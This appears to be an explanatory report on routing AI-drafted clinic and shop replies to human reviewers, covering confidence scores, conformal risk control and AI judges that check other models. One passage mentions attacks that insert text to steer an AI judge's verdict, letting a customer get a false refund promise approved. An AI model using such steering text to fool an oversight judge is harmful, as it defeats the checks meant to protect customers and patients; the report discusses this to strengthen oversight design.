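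Tobey and colleagues report that the legislature passed AB 2575, which was also awaiting signature in mid-September. The California Nurses Association co-sponsored the bill. The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, opposed an earlier version, possibly because the ban would apply to anyone who "used" the AI, including doctors who run their own practices. Provider groups have nevertheless asked for something similar at the federal level. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that they want FDA to make technology companies responsible for these products' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

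The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. If a defective product injures someone, a third party's contributing mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. For example, the manufacturer of a defective drafting system would still be liable to an injured patient even if a nurse had carelessly approved the draft. The directive covers injury and damage to property but not purely financial losses such as an overpriced ticket.

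Developers can reasonably reply that they may not know what is in a patient's record, how a clinic has connected their software to it, or how many drafts each nurse has to check. A reviewer who could never be liable would also have less reason to read carefully.

If most competent physicians would miss an error, as in the message simulation, a physician who misses it may not be negligent, although courts can find that a common practice is careless. A patient could therefore lose a case against the reviewer because reviewers often miss such errors.

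The loss would fall more fairly on whoever could most easily have prevented it. That would be the developer if the software dropped the surgical history, the clinic if it allowed 20 seconds per draft, and the nurse if she ignored a warning on her screen. This would also give organisations better incentives. A clinic that can pass the cost of errors to its nurses will spend too little on preventing them, and the nurses cannot buy better software or hire more reviewers.

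## How can a system choose which cases a person should see?

An organisation that cannot have a person review every output, and is not legally required to, needs a way to choose which ones a person sees. Software can choose them using fixed rules, a measure of how doubtful each answer is, or a model trained on past mistakes.

### What routing has to achieve

Suppose a share p of outputs is wrong. An automated check with detection rate a and false alarm rate b then sends a person this share of all cases:

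p·a + (1 − p)·b

If she catches a share d′ of the errors that reach her, she and the check together catch a·d′ of all errors. A person who reviewed everything would catch d. Routing therefore catches more errors than full review only if a·d′ is greater than d, or

d′ > d/a

For example, if 4 percent of outputs are wrong, and an automated check flags 80 percent of the wrong outputs and 5 percent of the correct ones, the reviewer sees 8 percent of all cases (3.2 percent that are wrong and 4.8 percent that are correct). If she would catch 30 percent of errors when reviewing every case, she must catch more than 37.5 percent of the errors in her shorter queue to do better, because the check misses a fifth of all errors.

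That seems achievable. In the shorter queue, 40 percent of the outputs are wrong instead of 4 percent, so the reviewer's attention should fade less. If she spends the same total time, she has 12.5 times as long for each case. But a fifth of the errors never reach her, so she and the system together can't catch more than 80 percent. A reviewer who already catches 90 percent should keep reviewing everything, if the organisation can afford it. Routing is most attractive where full review works badly, as it seems to with patients' messages.

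### Fixed rules

The simplest check is a list of cases the AI may not handle alone. A shop might exclude refunds above £200, and a clinic might exclude any message about a blood thinner. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) includes rules of this kind for sorting messages by urgency. The rules treat a fever in a baby under three months as an emergency, and call for escalating sooner if the patient is pregnant, elderly or has a weakened immune system.

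A rule sends every message that matches it to a person, however confident the AI is. That includes easy cases, so a long list of rules soon sends most messages to staff. Rules can also miss cases: one that searches for the names of blood thinners will miss a patient who writes "my heart pills".

In customer service, a rule can also use the conversation so far. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system in which signals in a chat can prompt a proposed handover, but a fixed policy determines whether it happens. The policy uses running records of the system's requests for clarification and the customer's requests for a person, so a single keyword does not trigger a handover. The risk is that customers who have to repeat themselves will be angry by the time they reach a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), about an agent that sorts cases for a regulated business, reports precision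 and recall above 90 percent for handovers. This means that more than 90 percent of the customers the agent handed over needed a person, but it could have missed nearly 10 percent of those who did.

Rules are also useful for topics where a system has few past examples. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a support system at the company T-Tech that never works alone on such topics, because its learned check may be unreliable there.

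### Confidence scores

Rules sort cases by topic, while a confidence score is meant to sort individual answers. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the answers with a score of 90 percent are right. To be useful for routing, scores also have to rank right answers above wrong ones. If an AI is right 89 percent of the time and gives every answer a score of 89 percent, its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

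The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested this in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (2025). They asked nine models to answer 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models gave high ratings whether they were right or wrong, and the ratings' AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones ranged from 0.51 to 0.70. The token probability, the probability the model calculated for the answer letter it chose, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.87.

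GPT-4o was the most accurate of the nine models, with 89 percent of its answers right. A cut-off on its token probability flagged 87 percent of its wrong answers and 21 percent of its right ones, so about 28 percent of all answers would go to a person. Of the answers not flagged, 98 percent were right. The reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors under full review would need to catch about 34.5 percent of the errors she receives to catch as many in total. The researchers seem to have chosen the cut-off on the same questions they used to test it, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

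Exam questions also suit this method unusually well because the whole answer is one letter. A reply to a patient contains many tokens, most of which have little to do with whether the advice is safe. Some developers withhold token probabilities, so Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini.

A system can also let the model decide which cases to send to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models make predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, online comments and film ratings, then choose whether to act or escalate. By the same rule as for review, if a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 75 percent. The models' own thresholds varied widely, even within one family. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its chance of being right was 53 percent,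 while GPT-5-nano escalated that often when its chance was 91 percent. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and having it reason for longer raised its share of correct escalation decisions from 64.7 to 87.1 percent. The tasks were not medical or support conversations, but the results suggest that switching models can greatly change how many cases reach staff, even if the new model is just as accurate.

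### Setting a cut-off on the risk–coverage curve

Whatever the source of the score, the organisation has to choose a cut-off. In an invented example, experts carefully check 199 of a clinic's past drafts and find eight wrong. Software has given each draft a doubt score from 0 to 100, and the wrong ones scored 95, 90, 82, 74, 61, 45, 30 and 8.

| Lowest score sent to a person | Drafts sent | Coverage | Wrong drafts released | Share of released drafts that are wrong |
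|---|---|---|---|---|
| None sent | 0 | 100% | 8 | 4.0% |
| 61 | 24 | 88% | 3 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 83 | 58% | 1 | 0.9% |
| 8 | 160 | 20% | 0 | 0% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the last column against coverage for every possible cut-off. Risk falls as coverage falls if the score is useful, but the curve is roughly flat if the score is useless, because the drafts sent to a person are no worse than the rest.

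The clinic can start with a limit on errors and choose the highest coverage that meets it, or start with the number of drafts its staff have time to review and see whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Each further error tends to take more reviews to catch. Here, moving the cut-off from 61 to 30 catches two more errors but requires 59 more reviews, and catching the last error requires another 77. Ye and colleagues caution that summaries of these curves are hard to compare between tasks, so a supplier's curve for exam questions is a poor guide to portal messages.

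### Asking the same question many times

If a model's token probabilities are unavailable or unhelpful, software can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would not work, because a model can give the same advice in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model can assess. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

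H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If the shop's assistant is asked about the coat ten times and gives the return period as 60 days in seven answers and 30 days in three, H is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. H is zero if all ten answers agree and reaches its maximum of ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.27 for the coat.

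Checking whether a model's answers agree in meaning takes a lot of computing. *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* generated 15 answers to each question about a medical image and compared the meaning of every pair, or 105 pairs per question. A patient using a portal can wait for this check more easily than a customer in a chat window.

The more serious problem is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The shop's assistant finds the outdated help page whenever it searches, so all ten answers would probably be 60 days, and the entropy would be zero.

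A model can also repeat a wrong answer when no document has misled it. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, sampled 20 answers to each question from two small Qwen models. On maths problems, agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. On questions from Indian medical entrance exams, it was almost useless unless all 20 answers matched, and even then only 79 percent of the larger model's answers and 68 percent of the smaller one's were right. Products usually run on much larger models, which should do better, but a clinic would need to test that on its own messages.

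*Semantic Energy* (2025) tries to catch some of these confident errors by using the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. Where semantic entropy showed little doubt, the method improved the AUROC by more than 13 percent on average. It might help when the model has learned a fact poorly, but the raw scores don't show whether a help page is out of date.

### When two models agree

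Two different models may make different mistakes, so agreement between them could be better evidence that an answer is right than one model agreeing with itself. Zhou and Li tested this on 300 patient messages from an online consultation site. Each model assigned every message one of four levels of care. In a simulation, the system accepted the level if both models chose it, and otherwise sent the message to a person. The five pairs of models disagreed on 32 to 43 percent of messages.

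| Level both models chose | How often it was right, across five pairs |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
| Urgent review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency care | 45–56% |

Most of the errors behind the figure for urgent review were on the cautious side, which makes it less alarming. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 agreed on "urgent" for 66 messages and were wrong about 49 of them. The 300 messages included 26 emergencies, and the two models had correctly agreed on ten of those, so at most 16 of the 49 errors could have been emergencies. At least 33 of the 49 patients therefore needed less than urgent care. Such errors take up staff time, whereas an error on self-care always means too little care, because self-care is the lowest level.

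Zhou and Li suggest that clinics could consider automatically accepting cases where a pair agrees on self-care and auditing those decisions. People would still review urgent and emergency cases. For the pair that was most often right about self-care, this would have covered only 47 of the 300 messages (16 percent), with one error. With so few cases, the true error rate could be nearly one in ten. The reference labels are also imperfect. Claude drafted them, and two researchers, who were not acting as clinicians, revised 38 percent of those for the test messages.

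Agreement is worth little when both models receive the same faulty input. Any two models that read the shop's old help page would tell the customer she has 60 days. (Having a second model judge the first one's answer is a different method.)

### Does the patient's tone change the result?

Software that reads a patient's message can also react to how the patient writes. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o reword clinical cases to sound more colourful or more anxious, or to change or remove the patient's gender. Ten physicians and five models then judged whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7 percent of the time, about as often as individual physicians did. On the colourful versions, its accuracy fell by 10 points.

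A rewording can accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewordings, accuracy still fell by about 3.5 points for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 13 for Qwen2.5 and 14 for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one point, but this result is less informative than the models' losses because the way the cases were selected left little room for it to change.

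The models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. A clinic can test this by rewording 100 of its own past messages and counting how many end up in a different queue. It should also count unnecessary escalations, since most of the models recommended unneeded care more often than the physicians did.

### Learning when a person would do better

Learned deferral trains a model on people's errors as well as the AI's. For each case, the model estimates how likely the AI and the person are to be wrong, and it sends the case to the person if her advantage is large enough to justify her time. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of being wrong about a rash and the available doctor has a 40 percent chance, the case should not go to that doctor, even though the AI is unsure.

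Researchers have worked on systems that choose which cases to send to a person since at least 2018, and Google DeepMind's CoDoC applied this approach to medical scans in 2023. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) tested a newer system on chest X-rays that several human readers had each assessed. The system can leave a case to the AI, send it to a person, or send it to a person with the AI's advice. It worked better than the AI alone, people alone, people who were always shown the AI's advice, and a system without the third option. The result fits the evidence on automation bias, because a reader who would be misled by the AI on a case is better off not seeing its answer.

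An X-ray reading is easier to mark right or wrong than a reply to a patient. On clinical text, *L2D-Clinical* (2026) learned when to pass a case from one model to another, so it did not have to predict any person's errors. Borovkov and colleagues describe a customer service system that suggests steps for operators to accept or correct. The company used the operators' responses to train a second model, called a critic, to predict whether an operator would accept a step. The system acts alone only when the critic's score is above a cut-off, which the company sets so that operators would accept a required share of the steps that score above it, for example 90 percent.

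In production, this system completed 45 percent of sessions without an operator. In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, it reduced average operator time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, and blind ratings showed no significant change in quality. The critic was slightly more precise than a check based on the model's own confidence.

But the critic learns what operators accept, which only roughly matches what is correct. About 37 percent of rejections came from operators' preferences or from optional steps. The critic also does not predict whether the operator would do better, which full learned deferral requires. The full method needs past cases that include the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer, and few clinics have many of those.

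### Conformal risk control

A cut-off that worked on past cases may do worse on new ones, because the past cases may have been easier by chance. Conformal risk control allows for this. It starts with a calibration set of n past cases whose correct answers are known. Each case has a loss of 1 if the output is wrong and the system would release it without review, and 0 otherwise. R̂ is the average loss in the calibration set at a given cut-off. The organisation sets a limit α and chooses the cut-off with the fewest reviews that satisfies

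(n/(n + 1))·R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

When each loss is either 0 or 1, this means that (missed errors + 1)/(n + 1) must be no more than α. The formula adds one imaginary case to the calibration set and counts it as a missed error.

For the clinic's 199 drafts, a limit of 2 percent allows three missed errors, because (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) is 2 percent. The cut-off of 61 meets this limit. A limit of 1 percent allows only one missed error, so the cut-off drops to 30, and the clinic must review 83 drafts instead of 24. With fewer than 99 calibration cases, no cut-off could meet a 1 percent limit, even if it missed nothing, and the clinic would have to review every draft.

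The method guarantees that the next output has a probability of at most α of being both wrong and released without review. This requires the next case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which means that every order of the old and new cases was equally likely. Cases drawn at random from the same unchanging population meet this condition. The method also requires that sending more cases to a person never increases the loss, which is true here because the loss counts only wrong outputs released without review.

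The probability in this guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a cut-off whose true error rate is above α. It is also an average over patients, so the error rate can be much higher for some groups. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of released drafts that are wrong. If only 20 percent of drafts go out unreviewed, a limit of 2 percent of all drafts would allow one in ten of the released drafts to be wrong. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes a method called COIN that limits the error rate among released drafts instead. Simply tuning a cut-off on past data gives neither guarantee, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges this about its own cut-offs.

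Most importantly for a clinic, this loss treats every reviewed draft as safe. With the cut-off at 30, the reviewer receives seven of the eight wrong drafts. If she catches half of them on average, 3.5 still go out, along with the one the check missed. About 2.3 percent of all drafts are then wrong when they reach patients, above the clinic's limit of 1 percent.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE: A Conformal Safety Layer for Medical Summarization*, tested the method on AI summaries of medical documents. CARE (unrelated to Keeta's system of the same name) flags only the doubtful sentences in a summary. The researchers set a limit of 15 percent on the share of summaries that could contain an unflagged unsupported sentence. Across five sets of documents, the average share among new summaries was between 6 and 13 percent. The system flagged 8 to 24 percent of sentences and caught 83 to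 95 percent of the unsupported ones. Meeting the same limit by rejecting whole summaries would have meant rejecting 28 to 84 percent of them.

Checking for omissions took much more work. A related method marked sentences in the original document that the summary might have missed. For three of the five sets, which contained long documents, it marked 62 to 72 percent of the original sentences, so a doctor would still have to read most of the document.

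Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, about half of them with the system's marks. They found 50 percent of the omissions when they worked without the marks. In the reviews with marks, 79 percent were either marked by the system or found by the clinician, and the reviews took no longer. But the 79 percent includes omissions that the system marked and the clinician ignored. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50 to 60 percent, which could be due to chance (P = 0.08), and they edited flagged unsupported sentences about as often as unflagged ones. The study is small, but its results are a reason not to assume that d′ will be high.

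The guarantee also depends on the quality of the calibration set's labels, which came from GPT-5. When Bedi and colleagues used clinicians' labels for a set of consultation summaries, the average share of omissions left unmarked was 21 percent with one clinician's labels, above the 15 percent limit, and 7 percent with another's.

### Facts the patient never mentioned

A score based on the message and the draft cannot reflect a fact missing from both. The man with the swollen leg does not mention his knee replacement. A model could suggest a strain all 20 times it is asked, a second model could agree, and nearly all similar drafts for other patients may have been right.

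Zhou and Li think missing details partly explain why urgent cases were so hard, because urgency often depends on how symptoms developed or what other illnesses the patient has. They instruct the models to set a separate flag when a message lacks information. But a model may not detect what is missing, so it is safer for ordinary software to check the inputs too. If a message mentions a swollen leg and the surgical history has not loaded, the draft should go to a nurse whatever its confidence score.

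### When the cases change

A cut-off chosen for last year's patients may be wrong for this year's. Suppose the clinic's system releases a wrong draft for 0.5 percent of ordinary patients and 5 percent of patients who have recently had surgery. If a tenth of patients have had recent surgery, the overall rate is 0.95 percent, which is within a 1 percent limit even though the rate for surgical patients is five times that limit. If a new surgical unit raises their share to 30 percent, the overall rate rises to 1.85 percent, even if the software doesn't change.

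In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a single cut-off for all groups failed to keep individual groups within the risk limit in 47 percent of trials after a moderate change in the mix of cases. Separate cut-offs would help, but each group would then need its own calibration set, with at least 99 cases for a 1 percent limit. T-Tech similarly trains a separate critic for each group of topics. If the warning signs for one group get worse, for example because more operators are correcting finished sessions, the company turns off automation for that group and collects new examples.

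Routing can also hide a change, because if experts give verdicts only on the cases they review, nobody learns whether the answers released without review were right. Saketos and colleagues show that after a few lucky results, a system can rate a type of answer as reliable, stop sending it for review, and so never receive the evidence that would correct the rating. Their algorithm uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy until it has enough reviews. A simpler protection is to also audit a small random sample of confident answers. The shop could find its old help page this way.

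### When the queue is full

False alarms can fill the queue quickly. Suppose the shop has 1,000 chats a day, each review takes four minutes, and the check sends 8 percent of chats to a person. One employee can finish the 80 reviews in five hours and 20 minutes. If the false alarm rate rises from 5 to 10 percent, she gets 128 reviews, which take more than eight and a half hours. If she works eight hours a day, a backlog will build up.

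Saketos and colleagues calculated how to minimize the combined penalty for errors, reviews and waiting when experts have limited time. The cut-off should depend on the length of the queue, because each case the system adds may delay later ones. Their main experiment penalized an error four times as heavily as a review, so without a penalty for waiting, the cut-off would again be a 75 percent chance of being right. With their waiting penalty, it is at most about 69 percent and falls further as the queue grows. When the queue is full, the system releases every answer.

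A shop might accept this, but in a clinic the most doubtful drafts would go out unread on the busiest days. In the calculation, every question must either get the AI's answer or join the queue. A clinic can instead hold back doubtful drafts, send the patients affected its fixed emergency advice, and stop the AI from taking on new topics until staff have caught up.

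## Can a second AI model check the first?

A confidence score is based only on the model that wrote the answer. An AI judge, a language model that assesses another model's output, can compare the answer with outside evidence. It is fast and cheap enough that a shop or clinic could use it to check every reply. But because it is also a language model, it may miss the first model's mistakes.

### How an AI judge works

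The judge receives the customer's or patient's message, the draft reply, some evidence and a rubric. In the shop, the evidence would be the order and the current returns policy. In the clinic, it would be the patient's record and clinical guidelines. The rubric is a list of criteria, such as "fail the reply if it promises a refund that the policy does not allow".

A judge can score a whole reply at once, but the result tends to be vague if the judge is only asked to rate quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes a more precise method. Software splits the text into claims, which are single statements that can each be true or false. It then searches the record for passages about each claim, and the judge labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

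The shop's reply about the coat makes three claims: the customer bought it 40 days ago, the shop accepts returns for 60 days, and she will get her £90 back within a week of the coat's arrival. Her order supports the first claim, but the current policy contradicts the second, so the reply fails. If the search finds the outdated help page instead, the judge will label the second claim as supported and pass the reply.

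When a claim fails, the software can delete the sentence, return the draft to the first model with the judge's reason, or send the case to a person. An automatic rewrite suits a customer waiting in a chat window, but the model may reword the false claim until it passes. The "not found" label is the hardest to act on because the model may have invented the claim, the search may have missed the right passage, or the claim may be general advice, such as "drink plenty of water", that no patient's record would contain.

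Only six of the 134 studies gave the judge evidence retrieved from sources such as guidelines or patients' records. Nearly all relied on written instructions to the judge, sometimes with a reference answer to compare against.

### Checking the reply about the swollen leg

The table shows how a judge might assess the AI's draft with and without the patient's surgical record.

| Part of the draft | Judge sees the message and general guidance on strains | Judge also sees the knee replacement |
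|---|---|---|
| "A strain is likely" | Supported | Doubtful |
| "Rest and raise the leg" | Supported | Supported, if it is a strain |
| "Get in touch if it is no better in a week" | Supported | Unsafe until someone rules out a clot |
| No warning about breathlessness or chest pain | No claim to check | No claim to check |

Every claim passes if the judge doesn't have the record, but a good judge that has it should stop the draft. It should do so even though the record doesn't strictly contradict the first claim, since a man with a new knee can still strain his calf. The missing warning appears in neither column because the method checks only the sentences in the draft.

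The judge needs a list of what the reply should contain to find an omission. For a swollen leg, the list could require a question about recent surgery and a warning about the signs of a clot, and the draft would fail on both. Someone with clinical knowledge has to write a list for each common complaint, and the judge will miss anything left off it.

In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also criticize current practice for assessing what outputs contain rather than what they omit, such as a drug allergy left out of a fluent discharge summary. None of the 49 studies they reviewed examined whether the judge had access to the individual patient's circumstances or took them into account. A judge without that information has an easier job than a clinician, so a high score on that job is little evidence that it would catch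 the knee replacement.

### How often do judges agree with experts?

The two reviews find that judges often agree with experts, particularly on well-defined tasks. In 13 studies compared by Li, Li and colleagues, the judge and the experts gave the same verdict 66 to 96 percent of the time, with a median of 83 percent. In one study of hospital summaries, a judge that checked 13,290 claims agreed with clinicians on 89 percent of them. On mental health counselling, where the criteria are more subjective, another judge's agreement rate was 73 percent.

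Li, Akhtar and colleagues find a similar pattern. Agreement ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation, but from 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges are only roughly comparable because the studies used different statistics. Part of the problem is that experts disagree with one another. In one large evaluation, a panel of AI judges scored 0.47 for agreement with clinicians, who scored 0.43 for agreement among themselves. An AI judge can therefore match a typical clinician on hard questions and still be an unreliable guide to the right answer.

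The result also depends on which experts the judge is compared with. Li, Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 percent of the time but with the majority only 51 percent of the time, so a supplier could truthfully advertise the higher figure without mentioning the lower one.

Many studies did little to validate their judges. Of the 49 studies in the smaller review, 13 used no human evaluators, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any bias, such as a preference for longer answers or for whichever answer came first.

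Almost all of this research took place away from live care. Li, Li and colleagues describe most of the evidence as retrospective, meaning researchers ran judges on old cases or standard test sets. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found one system in production and four prototypes, and they think the most urgent need is for prospective studies in live clinics. One safe way to start is a silent trial, in which the judge assesses real cases as they arrive but nobody acts on its verdicts. Larger tests are coming. According to *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026), the US regulator is paying a company to develop a panel of AI judges for radiology reports, using 1 million exams.

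Both reviews cover only healthcare. Checking answers about a shop's returns policy is closer to the more structured tasks they cover, so an AI judge might do well there, but the shop would have to test that on its own chats.

### Agreement can hide missed errors

An organisation that wants to release answers unread needs to know how many wrong ones the judge will pass, and an agreement rate does not tell it. Suppose 4 percent of a clinic's drafts are wrong, and the clinic tries three invented judges. Cohen's kappa, a common measure in these studies, corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

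κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| | Passes everything | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0% | 80% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Agreement with experts | 96.0% | 94.4% | 97.1% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Residual error, if staff correct every flagged error | 4.0% | 0.8% | 2.4% |

The useless judge agrees with the experts more often than Judge A does, even though Judge A catches most of the errors. Kappa is enough to identify the useless judge but not to distinguish Judge A from Judge B, which misses three times as many errors. In the ten studies that Li, Li and colleagues compare, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, but even the high values don't show what share of the errors was caught.

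AI judges can also do much worse on the cases that matter. In one of those studies, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with people about whether medical concepts were valid (κ = 0.78), but agreement fell to κ = 0.24 when researchers altered the concepts.

Detection rates also need careful interpretation because they depend on who decided which outputs were wrong. In Bedi and colleagues' test of medical summaries, GPT-5 supplied the labels. Any unsupported sentence that GPT-5 missed was not counted as an error, so the checker's detection rate did not fall if it missed the sentence too.

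### Kind words and missing safety steps

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) shows one way an unsafe answer can get past a judge. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Three clinicians wrote medical scenarios, some with misleading wording, missing context or contradictory details. Eleven models answered 690 of them, and GPT-5 scored the answers on a rubric with seven dimensions.

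People then reviewed 760 answers, about 10 percent of the total. These included every high-risk scenario, every case where the judge's verdict conflicted with the rubric, and a random selection of routine answers. Most of their corrections concerned safety-critical subjects such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. The automated scoring tended to overrate answers that sounded empathetic but left out a necessary safety step. It also missed some cases where a model changed its recommendation for no clinical reason after the patient's demographic details were edited.

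This is good evidence that the failure happens but poor evidence of how often. The reviewers chose most of the difficult cases deliberately, so their correction rate would not apply to ordinary messages. They also saw only a sample of the routine answers, so they could have missed errors that the judge confidently passed. Feier and colleagues all work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

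A judge with this weakness could approve the draft about the swollen leg, which is friendly but has no warning. In a shop, it could make the less serious mistake of passing a warm apology that never explains how to get the refund.

Customers also have a motive to fool a shop's judge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite attacks on general-purpose judges that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, though other methods did less well. Some of these attacks add text to the answer to steer the judge's verdict. A customer who gets the shop's assistant to repeat such text might get a false promise approved, so a large refund should depend on the order record, not just the judge's verdict.

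### When both models make the same mistake

If a clinic's first model is wrong in 4 percent of its drafts and a second model misses 20 percent of those errors, the clinic might expect 0.8 percent of all drafts (0.04 × 0.20) to be wrong and still pass the check. This estimate assumes that the second model is as likely to miss the first model's errors as it was to miss those in the test that produced the 20 percent figure.

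That assumption can easily fail. Suppose the judge misses 10 percent of careless slips, such as a wrong date, and 70 percent of errors that come from a gap in medical knowledge. In the test, only one in six of the errors researchers planted involved a knowledge gap, and the judge missed 20 percent overall. But five in six of the drafting model's real errors come from knowledge gaps that the judge shares. The same judge therefore misses 60 percent of the real errors, and 0.04 × 0.60, or 2.4 percent, of all drafts are wrong and get through.

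Errors are correlated when one model is more likely to be wrong on the cases where the other is wrong. In the invented shop, where an uncaught error costs $30, the correlation raises the remaining loss from 24 to 72 cents per reply. In the clinic, where an uncaught error costs $5,000, it raises the loss from $40 to $120 per message. Without the judge, the losses would be $1.20 and $200, so the judge still helps in both places. That might satisfy the shop, but the clinic wanted no more than one wrong reply in 200, and it would miss that target even without the correlation.

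The 4 percent error rate is invented but plausible. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues asked models 1,664 questions about the real records of 183 patients undergoing breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The best model was right 95.3 percent of the time, and 2.9 percent of its outputs contained clinically significant errors. The researchers also reworded each question, and in 0.96 percent of responses one wording produced the right answer and the other a clinically significant error. Asking the same model again in different words would therefore expose some serious errors, but probably not most.

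### Do more judges help?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues calculate what happens with three judges that are each wrong 15 percent of the time. If the judges check different things in turn, such as facts, medicines and clarity, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.15)³ = 0.39

If instead all three check the same thing and the majority decides, the verdict is wrong when two or three of them are wrong. With independent errors, the probability is

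3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 0.061

(They give 0.057, apparently because they left out the case where all three judges are wrong.) With a correlation of 0.6 between the judges, they estimate that the majority is wrong 11.4 percent of the time. The clinic would pay for three judges and avoid only about a quarter of the errors that one judge would make.

The figure of 0.6 is a rough guess based on a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. That rate is direct evidence that models share mistakes, though it is not a correlation. Models from the same company or with the same design tended to share more mistakes.

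The obvious remedy is to choose a judge from a different developer. Many researchers have not done so, and 27 of the 49 studies in the smaller review used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges. In the larger review, panels that mixed developers had some of the highest agreement rates, and a panel of models from four companies had the highest, at 96 percent. But that panel checked multiple-choice questions based on guidelines, which is fairly easy. Li, Li and colleagues know of no large controlled comparison that gave single judges and panels the same clinical task, so mixing developers probably helps, but nobody knows how much.

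Giving the judge different evidence may matter more than choosing a judge from a different developer. A judge that receives the surgical history can stop the draft about the leg even if the same model wrote that draft. An organisation should therefore give the judge its own access to the records and policies, not just what the first model received.

To measure the correlation, an organisation needs real errors from its own system. Experts would check a random set of drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and count how many of the wrong ones the judge had passed. At an error rate of 4 percent, finding 50 errors takes about 1,250 drafts, and more if the experts miss some. Even then, a measured miss rate of 60 percent would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. A shop can find more errors with little extra work by checking refused returns and complaints, which reveal some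 of the false promises.

### The MedJUDGE risk tiers

Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose a framework called MedJUDGE, which sets stricter requirements for AI judges as the risk to patients rises.

| Tier | Examples | Limit on the judging system's error rate | If the system exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (low) | Research questions, training, literature summaries | 30% | Report the error rate |
| B (moderate) | Checking notes and summaries that a clinician must verify | 10% | Use more varied models, fewer stages or human checks of flagged cases |
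| C (high) | Triage, diagnosis, medication alerts | 5% | Redesign the system and have people verify all safety-critical outputs |

An AI judge that decides whether to send the reply about the leg would belong in tier C, which none of the 49 studies reached.

The limits are starting points that nobody has validated. The 30 percent figure comes from how often physicians disagreed in one evaluation, and the other two are stricter. All three count false alarms and missed errors equally. If the clinic tested its hypothetical judges on ordinary drafts, the judge that passes every draft would be wrong 4 percent of the time and meet the limit for tier C, while Judge A would be wrong 5.6 percent of the time and fail.

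MedJUDGE includes a better test for this purpose, which is to give the judge known errors of varying severity. For tiers B and C, an organisation may not deploy a judge until it has passed this and the framework's other critical tests. The framework also calls for repeating a fixed set of test cases after deployment, which is useful because developers sometimes change their models without notice. It requires a formal review if staff override more than 15 percent of the judge's verdicts, but this is a weaker check because a low override rate can also mean that staff have stopped reading.

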